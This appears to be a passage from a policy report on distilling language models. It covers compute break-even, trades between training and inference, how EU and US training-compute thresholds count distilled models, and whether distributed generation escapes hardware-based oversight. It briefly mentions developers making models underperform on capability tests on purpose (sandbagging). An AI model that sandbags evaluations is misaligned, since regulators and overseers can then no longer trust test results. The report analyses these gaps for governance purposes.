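| 1 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 100 trillion | 8.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

When the teacher is much larger than the student, the student breaks even after serving about as many tokens as the teacher generated, which here is 2 trillion. This is because the teacher uses as much compute to write a token for the training set as to write one for a user. The break-even point therefore depends mostly on the keep rate, the share of generated tokens kept for training. At a keep rate of 10%, the student breaks even after about 10 trillion served tokens, and at 1%, after about 100 trillion. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the data by rewriting web pages, the break-even point would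 fall to about 70 billion served tokens, though the student might be better or worse.

How quickly the student saves as much compute as was used to produce it depends on traffic. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the student would reach this point in three weeks. At 1 billion tokens a day, it would take nearly six years, and by then probably nobody would be using it.

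A student that can handle only some requests takes longer to save the compute spent training it. Suppose it attempts every request first and the developer sends its failures to the teacher. If the student succeeds half the time, the break-even point doubles to about 4.3 trillion tokens. If it succeeds less than 2% of the time, running it first uses more compute than it saves. This assumes the developer can recognise failures without extra work, which is realistic for code with good tests but not for most questions.

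All these savings are relative to serving the teacher. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to serve as a directly trained model of the same size, so distillation is worth its compute over direct training only if it produces better answers.

The student has to serve 103 trillion tokens before its serving compute equals the 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP used to make it.

### Whether cheaper answers reduce total inference

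The student uses a fiftieth of the teacher's compute per token, so total inference compute rises only if use grows more than fiftyfold. If price falls in proportion to compute and use grows as price^(−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand, total compute changes by a factor of 50^(e−1). It falls to about a seventh if e is 0.5 and rises about sevenfold if e is 1.5.

Recent industry figures are consistent with an elasticity above 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs as plummeting while usage grows faster, so total spending climbs. It calls this a Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that token supply is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. But neither source isolates the effect of price. Models also became more capable over the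 same period, which would probably have raised demand even if prices had stayed the same.

Scarcity makes a drop in total inference compute still less likely in the short run. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), that its customers consistently want more than its available compute can supply. A more efficient model then frees chips that other customers are waiting to use, so the number of answers rises while total inference compute stays at the chips' limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the industry's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A developer planning to distil should expect to serve more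 users with the same chips, and only a company with idle capacity should expect its compute bill to fall.

### Exchanging training for inference

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by using more compute per answer, which offsets part of the compute saved by its size. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how far different techniques let a developer trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. For each technique, they drew curves of equal performance and measured the range over which reducing either kind of compute by one order of magnitude requires increasing the other by less than six.

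| Technique | Range in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Range in inference per answer (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning, or removing parameters and retraining | About 1 | About 1 |
| Tree search in a board game | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Many attempts, with costly checking | 1 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, with cheap checking | 3 | 6 |

The first two techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute. At the largest scale tested, pruning cut inference compute about tenfold but took about five times the training compute, though the data came from image models that may have been larger than their task required. Search and repeated attempts use more inference compute, which lets a model with less training match one with more.

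How much search helped depended on how good the player already was. In Hex, a board game, weaker agents needed about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to make up for one order of magnitude less training. Close to perfect play, the rate almost reversed, and at perfect play no exchange was possible. The largest range, a million times more inference for a thousandth of the training, comes from AlphaCode, a coding system whose programs can be tested automatically. This is the weakest figure in the table because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range they had fitted, and because results on an easier set of mathematics problems stopped improving with more attempts.

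From these cases, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that most language tasks allow about one order of magnitude less training compute in exchange for one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Combining techniques might reduce training compute by two or three orders of magnitude, but the combined saving is usually smaller than the sum of the savings from each technique. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a similar rate, in which ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, until gains level off after a few orders of magnitude. He takes this rate from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds no independent support.

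None of these curves covers the long chains of thought that current reasoning models write before answering. Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data to fit a curve for this use of inference.

### The exchange rate for reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) made an estimate by matching benchmark results and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted models into bands of training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement with strict limits on training compute.

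His main result comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, and 1.4 would be a factor of 25. His figure could still be right if the two groups' training compute differed by a factor of about 7 instead of 10, but he doesn't mention such an adjustment.

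Both figures measure tokens. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and uses fewer FLOP per token, so the exchange rate is lower in FLOP. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, the models trained with 10^24 FLOP are about 3.2 times smaller, and fourteen times the tokens requires only 4.5 times the FLOP, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla describes his result as in line with that of Villalobos and Atkinson, but they measured compute. In FLOP, his result would fall below their range of one to two orders of magnitude, which would make extra inference a better substitute for training than it appears when measured in tokens.

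The square-root assumption doesn't always hold. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many FLOP per token because it has 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model.

Distillation could also distort the comparison. Epoch AI's training totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so some of the training compute that inference appears to replace may instead have been used by a teacher model. The best models in each group may also differ in age and training methods.

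In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models used enough tokens. Newer models generally scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before they stopped improving. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, so small models did not match the highest scores by using more tokens.

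**Differences by task.** The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same date. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is estimated from two settings, low and high reasoning effort, and might change with a third.

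Larger gpt-oss models tended to gain more from thinking on harder benchmarks. This points against Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on hard problems, a developer can't make up for missing training there by letting it think longer.

His data are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing, because few public results remain in each group once he sorts them by training compute, tokens and release date. Most training compute figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders. The benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics. His analysis covers longer thinking in a single run but leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

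### Choosing size and number of attempts together

Repeated attempts change the best model size as well as the compute needed for each answer. If a model makes k attempts at every request, its serving compute becomes 2NkD_served, the same as if it handled k times as many requests with one attempt each. A developer who plans on many attempts is therefore better off training a smaller model for longer.

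In Sardana and colleagues' example, the best model for serving 2 trillion tokens had about 7 billion parameters. If each request takes ten attempts and the quality per attempt stays the same, the same constants give an optimum of roughly 4 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training and running this model would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.7 × 10^23 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The true optimum is probably somewhat larger than 4 billion parameters, because the scaling law overestimates the value of data at about 1,000 training tokens per parameter.

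The best number of attempts depends on how the success rate changes with the model's size and training. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a joint formula to AlphaCode in which success rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on training compute. At low accuracy, a model with a hundredth of the training compute needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much inference to do equally well. Near perfect accuracy, a model with a ten-thousandth of the training compute needed a million times as much. The data cover only AlphaCode.

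In the running example, the student can make 50 attempts with the compute the teacher uses for one answer of the same length. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 50 succeeds 99.5% of the time. The odds are worse on real problems, because a model fails some of them on every attempt, and a user without a checker still has to pick the right answer from the 50. A developer can measure both effects by testing two or three model sizes at several values of k and comparing their success rates when N × k × tokens per attempt is equal.

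### Trends in model size and inference cost

Published models have moved steadily towards overtraining. Ruiloba Portilla divided each model's parameters by the Chinchilla-optimal number for its training compute and found that this ratio falls by about 42% a year. With the same compute, a model with fewer parameters can train on more tokens, so tokens per parameter roughly triple each year relative to the optimum.

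Part of this trend comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts models. Ruiloba Portilla counts only their active parameters, so they look very small compared with the sizes the Chinchilla rule recommends. Models also may not be able to keep shrinking. He cites work by Huang and others, which found that a model below a critical size uses its capacity on common tasks and never learns rare ones, however much data it is trained on.

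The price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than model size. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied token prices by the number of tokens models used to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, and tracked the cheapest model to reach each score. The median decline was 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold, but it dropped to 27-fold without the one threshold that included o1, an early and very expensive reasoning model. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a 9- to 900-fold decline a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. These are selling prices, so they reflect competition, profit margins and better chips as well as fewer FLOP per answer.

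Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses this decline to answer Ord, who argues that a shift towards inference creates a lasting expense because companies pay for inference every time a model is used. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, a task that needs a lot of expensive thinking today may soon need much less.

The same decline limits how long a developer has to recover the cost of a distilled student's training data. If prices fall by a factor of 27 to 73 a year, the price of equivalent answers halves every two to two and a half months. The break-even calculation compares the student with its teacher, but within a year another model will probably offer the same quality for far less than the teacher. A developer should count only the tokens that the student will serve before that happens.

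### How companies divide their compute

If developers can freely trade training compute for inference compute, they should use similar amounts of each. Epoch AI illustrates this with a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute at equal quality, the company can use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires α orders of magnitude more inference compute, the total is lowest when training takes a share of α/(1 + α). The values of α derived from Ruiloba Portilla's data range from 0.7, measured in FLOP, to his own figure of 1.4, measured in tokens, so training's share would be 40% to 58%. A company would depart from that split if it forecast demand imperfectly or if its techniques had reached their limits.

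Anthropic's filing gives the most detailed recent figures for one developer, but the last two rows of this table are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
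| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share of the total that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though revenue grew fourteenfold. Including free access, the 2026 figure is about a third. A shortage of compute may have limited serving, since Anthropic reports more demand than it could meet. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, based on press reports, implies about 40% for all of 2025.

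Besides training, the last row of the table includes inference for generating training data, for rollouts and for Anthropic's own use of Claude. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 10% to 23% of spending on research compute at three other developers. If Anthropic's share were similar, its final runs would have cost about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers would have cost two to four times as much. A developer choosing the size of a single model should compare the cost of serving with the cost of final runs, because much of the research budget pays for experiments and later models whatever size it chooses. On these assumptions, that comparison favours overtraining.

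The split is different in the wider market. The market-research firm Futurum (2026) estimates that training accounts for 41% of spending on AI platform infrastructure, down from 74% in 2022, and projects that it will fall to 28% by 2030. These figures cover one segment of the market, whose customers do not necessarily train their own frontier models. Neither split describes all AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

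Distillation also blurs these categories, because Anthropic counts the compute used to generate the answers it sells as serving a customer, even if the buyer uses them to train a student model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended filing gives no further detail on how much revenue comes from such use.

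## How to apply a training-compute threshold to a distilled model

Whether a distilled model crosses a legal threshold depends mainly on which compute the rule counts. In the running example, training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Including data generation raises the total to 1.65 × 10^24, and including the teacher's training raises it to 3.8 × 10^25. Under the EU's AI Act, the middle figure usually matters most, and it is below the level at which the heaviest duties begin. Those duties can still apply to the student for other reasons, especially if one company trained both models.

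### The procedure

1. Find the rule's definition of training compute for the particular test. One law can use two definitions, as the AI Act does.
2. List the compute behind the model: the student's training, generation (including discarded output), judging and filtering, the teacher's training, and the training of any weights the student started from. Mark each item as counted, not counted or unclear.
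3. Add up the counted items, then calculate a second total that includes the unclear ones. If the threshold lies between the two totals, ask the regulator.
4. Check the other routes. A regulator may be able to designate a model whatever its compute, or treat the student as a version of the teacher.

### The EU's two tests

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", including evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward this total.

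The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it will count training compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

For the first group, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. For this threshold, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The student in the running example used about half that much. But the figure is only an indicator, so a model below it still qualifies if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks competently. Distilled models are strong candidates for this exception because distillation can make a model more capable than its own training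 compute suggests.

For the 10^25 test, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission then lists exceptions.

| Item | Counted towards 10^25 FLOP? | Running example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Yes | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded output | Yes | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | No | None used |
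| Training a teacher whose outputs the student learns from | No | 3.6 × 10^25, left out |
| Training any weights the student starts from | Yes | None used |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None used |
| Evaluation that does not improve the model | No | Not estimated |

The total is 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. The guidelines do not mention judge models that filter the teacher's text. The general rule seems to include them, but a small judge would barely change the total.

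The keep rate, or the share of generated samples used for training, can determine whether a student model passes the threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. In the example, a keep rate below about 8% would require the teacher to generate more than 12.4 trillion tokens, which would put the student above 10^25 FLOP even though its size and the amount of text it trains on would stay the same. The Commission does not count a failed data-generation experiment if the developer discards all of its results, so developers need records that distinguish rejected samples from abandoned experiments.

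Publishing the data could have an even larger effect. At a keep rate of 1%, the count is 8 × 10^25 FLOP if the dataset is private and 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP if it is publicly accessible. The European Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reasoning makes more sense for a developer who downloads a dataset of unknown origin than for the developer who generated it, but the wording of the exception covers both.

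The teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total if the student starts from the teacher's weights, for example after pruning, but not if it learns only from the teacher's outputs. In the running example, starting from the teacher's weights would raise the total to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

Such distinctions can matter a great deal for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated pre-training compute of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is just 3% below the threshold. Adding the compute for attention, which the estimate omits, or for the model's later training could easily bring the total up to the threshold. But the compute for reinforcement learning of the specialist models it was distilled from would not count, because they are parent models in distillation. If DeepSeek-AI had instead combined the specialists by averaging their weights, the compute used to train them would count.

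The guidelines also leave unclear whether the 10^23 test counts the teacher's compute in soft-label distillation. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher scores 1 trillion tokens of existing text, it uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Those scores determine each update to the student, so this compute arguably contributes directly to the updates. If it counts, the teacher's scoring alone would put the student at eight times the threshold. The question matters less for the 10^25 test, where the general rule covers the teacher's scoring anyway.

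Providers may choose their own estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A developer who owns the teacher can usually meet this standard, but one who bought text from a commercial service may be unable to. The earlier estimates for the coding examples priced at $0.52 each differed by a factor of 20.

### When the student counts as the same model

A low FLOP total does not exempt a student if the law treats it as a version of its teacher. The European Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's life cycle, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes the boundaries hard to draw. On this view, a student distilled by the teacher's own provider could share the teacher's classification. The teacher in the example used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

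*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, applies similar reasoning to the first test. On its reading, smaller variants qualify if the larger originals did. This seems hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the teacher's training compute, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

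One way to reconcile the two is to decide which model is under assessment before adding up its compute. A student with its own large pre-training run looks like a new model, because the Commission treats such a run as the start of a model's life cycle. A student made by pruning the teacher and retraining it briefly looks like the old model. The student in the running example trained on a trillion tokens, so it looks more like a new model. But the guidelines explicitly name distillation, so a company that owns both models can't be sure this reading will hold.

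According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The student in the example would need more than 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning to pass that threshold, counting only the fine-tuning itself. Most companies that fine-tune an open model on a teacher's answers will stay far below the threshold.

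### Notification and designation

The provider must estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If not, it must keep monitoring its compute over the model's life. Distillation makes the early estimate easier when the teacher generates the data in advance. In the running example, 97% of the counted compute is used before the student's training begins, and the developer knows the keep rate by then.

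A provider over the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The student in the example would have a good case at a keep rate of 1%, because most of its large compute total would come from generating text that was then rejected. The provider would need evidence such as benchmark results, and the heavier duties would continue to apply while the Commission considered the argument. Safeguards are not a valid argument at this stage, because a model can have systemic risk even if its provider is managing that risk.

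The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to its guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Other thresholds

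American proposals have set a higher threshold than the EU's rule and contain less about distillation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares the EU's rule with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, and with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Treatment of distillation | Running example |
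|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose test | In force | 10^23 FLOP | Counts compute that directly updates the model | Below, unless the exception applies |
| EU systemic-risk test | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Counts private generation but not the teacher's training | Below |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Not addressed | Below on any count |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Possibly covered, but only if the teacher was | Below on any count |

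SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. It treated a copy with smaller modifications as a derivative of the original. A student trained from scratch on a teacher's text is not obviously a copy, so these provisions probably would not have covered ordinary distillation.

California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws on advanced models, and a developer needs to apply the first step of the procedure to each law separately. MIRI has proposed stricter international limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The student's training compute alone exceeds the lowest of these, and its total with generation exceeds the highest. Under limits this low, counting generation could determine whether a developer may train the model at all.

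### A test based on what can be reused

Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre appeared in the same year as the guidelines, propose a narrower count. They ask two questions about each computation:

- Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs made specifically for this model, which depend on the model's current state?

Under this test, computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. Self-play counts because each game depends on the current player. Generating an ordinary synthetic dataset does not count, because any number of other models could train on it. For soft-label distillation, the only teacher compute that counts is the compute used to run the teacher.

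In the running example, the test gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for a student trained on the teacher's text and 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one trained on the teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens of existing text. The second total is about 18 times the first, which is hard to justify by any likely difference in the students' abilities.

The treatment of soft labels also fits poorly with the second question. If the teacher scores text from the web, its probabilities don't depend on the student, so the developer can store them and use them to train many students. On-policy distillation fits better, because the teacher scores text written by the student being trained.

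The study acknowledges that it conflicts with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation. Its closing section gives two main reasons for leaving the data out of the count. First, rejection rates vary, so outsiders can't tell how much compute went into a finished dataset. But the developer can count the tokens its teacher generated, which is what the Commission asks for. Second, data outlasts the training run and may serve several models. This matters when dividing an industry's total compute among models, but a legal test applies to each model separately. Counting the same data for ten students is therefore not an error, though it may bring ten modest models under the law.

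The Commission's exception for public data addresses a third concern in the study, that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model generated it. The Commission's rule is therefore a compromise between the recital and what providers can find out.

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Their example is Tülu 405B, an open model that its developers trained to prefer better-rated answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the passes through a frozen reference copy, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. The exemption would not help in the running example under the Commission's rule, because generation makes up nearly all of the total.

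### Lowering the threshold for distilled models

Before the guidelines appeared, when the AI Act seemed not to address distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. The guidelines have not fully closed this gap, because they leave out the teacher's training and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical check on the compute that developers report, or on whether they have used distillation to avoid a threshold.

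Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. They also suggest an alternative, which is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the same factor that distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to about ten. With a tenfold reduction, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 10^24, and the running example's student would exceed it if the compute used to generate its training data counted.

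The evidence for a tenfold saving is weak for language models. Several of the examples compare the sizes of students and their teacher, BERT. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller and DistilBERT is 40% smaller, but a smaller student may not be as good as its teacher. The clearest comparisons at equal performance come from reinforcement-learning agents. In one, an agent helped by teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. For language models, a chart in the same analysis shows the best distilled models matching directly trained ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.

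The scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues gives similar figures for the earlier case of a 1-billion-parameter student with an existing 2-billion-parameter teacher, if we exclude the teacher's inference, as a narrow legal definition might.

| Student's training tokens | Saving in the student's training compute |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.5 times |
| 100 billion | 1.7 times |
| 500 billion | 1.1 times |

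A tenfold saving is more plausible in post-training, where Qwen3's on-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. But that saving applies to only one stage, and the model's pre-training takes the same compute either way. Lowering the threshold tenfold for all distilled models would therefore be too strict for many of them. It would also penalise them twice if the law also counted the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, because the teacher's work would both raise the student's total and lower its threshold.

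The other remedy needs a minimum size. Without one, the law would cover anybody who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers from a covered teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise this problem with fine-tuning, and would ignore any fine-tuning that uses 15% or less of the original training compute. They note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Llama. They expect their distillation rules to be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. That figure is little help in estimating how many students learn from those organisations' models.

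### Thresholds as a first filter

The researcher Sara Hooker is the strongest general critic of compute thresholds. According to Erben and colleagues' summary of her 2024 paper, she objects that small models often beat larger ones, that nobody has justified the chosen numbers scientifically, and that training compute doesn't capture gains from better data and methods. Fixed thresholds may also go out of date quickly. Distillation supports her first and third points because it improves a small model through the data it learns from.

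Erben and his co-authors reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold if it proved dangerous. Even the teacher in the running example would fall below 10^26 FLOP.

The reply is convincing for finding the largest training runs, because compute is known early and is hard to do without, but it is less convincing for distilled models. The Commission can designate a model only if it learns about it, and the threshold does not require providers below it to report. To find such models, the study suggests investigating any that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A good distilled student would stand out on this measure, but that would not show wrongdoing, since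 its provider may have followed the counting rules.

Toby Ord's objection concerns compute used after release. If using ten times as much inference compute improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, a model trained with 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match one at the EU threshold by using ten times as much inference compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because the companies that use a model decide how to run it. That is only partly true of reasoning models, because their developers train them to think at length. The defence of the threshold as an initial filter still holds, but tests of the models it selects have to allow as much inference compute as users will have.

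Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request where 10^11 would be normal. This is an increase of four orders of magnitude, not three as they state. A larger practical problem is that inference per request can change after release. The same model could exceed the threshold on a hard question but not on an easy one.

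The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate private training data, unlike the policies that Epoch AI described. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is therefore wrong about the EU when it claims that existing thresholds are all "silent on inference". The claim does hold for serving compute, which no EU threshold includes. Inference can still enter the assessment indirectly, because the Commission advises providers who contest a classification to describe the model's expected tool use and context length.

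The comparison behind the claim is also narrow. It covers the EU's rule, the revoked executive order and a non-statutory British code, but not the American state laws. Ansari's paper on hardware describes the British approach as voluntary evaluation, which does not depend on a threshold.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals would treat the running example differently under a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

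| Approach | Result for the student | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count private generation, as the EU does | Below, at 1.65 × 10^24 | Publishing the data can remove most of the total |
| Also count the teacher's training | Above, at 3.8 × 10^25 | Buyers of text rarely know the teacher's compute |
| Cover all students of covered teachers | Covered | Includes very small models |
| Lower the threshold tenfold | Above | Savings from distillation vary |
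| Test capabilities | Depends on the results | Tests come after training, and developers can manipulate them |
| Place duties on the company | Covered if one company trained both models | Misses companies that buy a teacher's text |

Counting the teacher's training compute would cover students whose teacher was never released, but it would give all students of the same teacher a similarly large total. A 1-billion-parameter student and a 100-billion-parameter student would both be far above the threshold, so regulators could learn almost nothing about either student from its total.

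Capability tests avoid the counting problem. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a rule applies whether the model's ability comes from training, a teacher or better data. Erben and colleagues list several drawbacks of capability tests: scores change with the wording of prompts, most benchmarks are narrow, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging).

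They also point out that a model can't be tested before it exists. This matters less for distilled models than for frontier ones, whose training runs typically last months. At the utilisation assumed earlier, the example's student needs 44,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 1,000 chips, so a regulator that waits for test results loses little time.

A threshold in dollars would be easier to apply to purchased data, and it would give generation more weight. At the prices assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training costs about $19 million, and the student and its data cost about $9 million. They would use nearly half of the limit in dollars, compared with a sixth in FLOP. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, well under half the figure used here, so a rule in dollars would need a detailed accounting standard. It would also need regular adjustment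 as computing gets cheaper.

If duties applied to companies, the split of compute between teacher and student wouldn't matter as long as both models belonged to the same developer. A company that used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to produce the two models would be covered whichever one it released. Company-level duties would work badly for a small company that distils from another developer's model through a commercial service, because most of the compute would be the seller's. A capability test is the better safeguard in that case, and generation compute can serve as an early warning where the developer can estimate it.

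## How to judge whether distributed inference escapes oversight

Spreading inference over many sites weakens any oversight that depends on finding large clusters of chips. It does less to hide who bought the chips, who rented them or who trained the teacher. But generating the data in the running example takes so few chips that most proposed monitoring would miss it even in a single building. A developer that buys a teacher's answers through a commercial service needs hardly any chips for generation.

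### Why generation spreads more easily than training

When many machines train one model in the conventional way, each holds a copy and processes its own share of a batch of text. The machines then exchange and average their corrections, and none can start the next batch until this is done. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculates how long this would take over home internet connections that upload about 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each machine would have to move about 5 terabytes per update, which would take 8 days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

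Generation has no such step, because each copy of the teacher can generate documents without communicating with the others. In the running example, the teacher's 2 trillion tokens take up about 8 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Collecting them in one place over 30 days requires about 25 megabits per second, less than half the upload speed of one home connection. Each site also downloads the teacher once. At 8 bits per parameter, the teacher is 400 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to download at 600 megabits per second. Soft labels need more traffic, since sending 100 probabilities per token multiplies the data more than a hundredfold, but data centres can handle that too.

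Developers can also train with less communication. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine makes up to 500 updates alone before the machines combine their results, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 machines gives a factor of 6. Generation has no equivalent penalty, because the quality of a teacher model's output doesn't depend on how many copies are running.

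### What still has to be in one place

Every site that generates text needs enough memory to hold the whole teacher. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which fits the example's teacher at 8 bits per parameter and leaves room for the documents being generated, so the smallest practical site is one such server. Memory needs depend on total parameters, not just active ones, so a mixture-of-experts teacher with 4 trillion parameters in total would need at least seven of these servers per site.

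The next table converts the running example into chips, again assuming 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip for training and 10^14 for generation.

| Task | FLOP | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | 33 million | 46,000 |
| Generation | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 6,200 |
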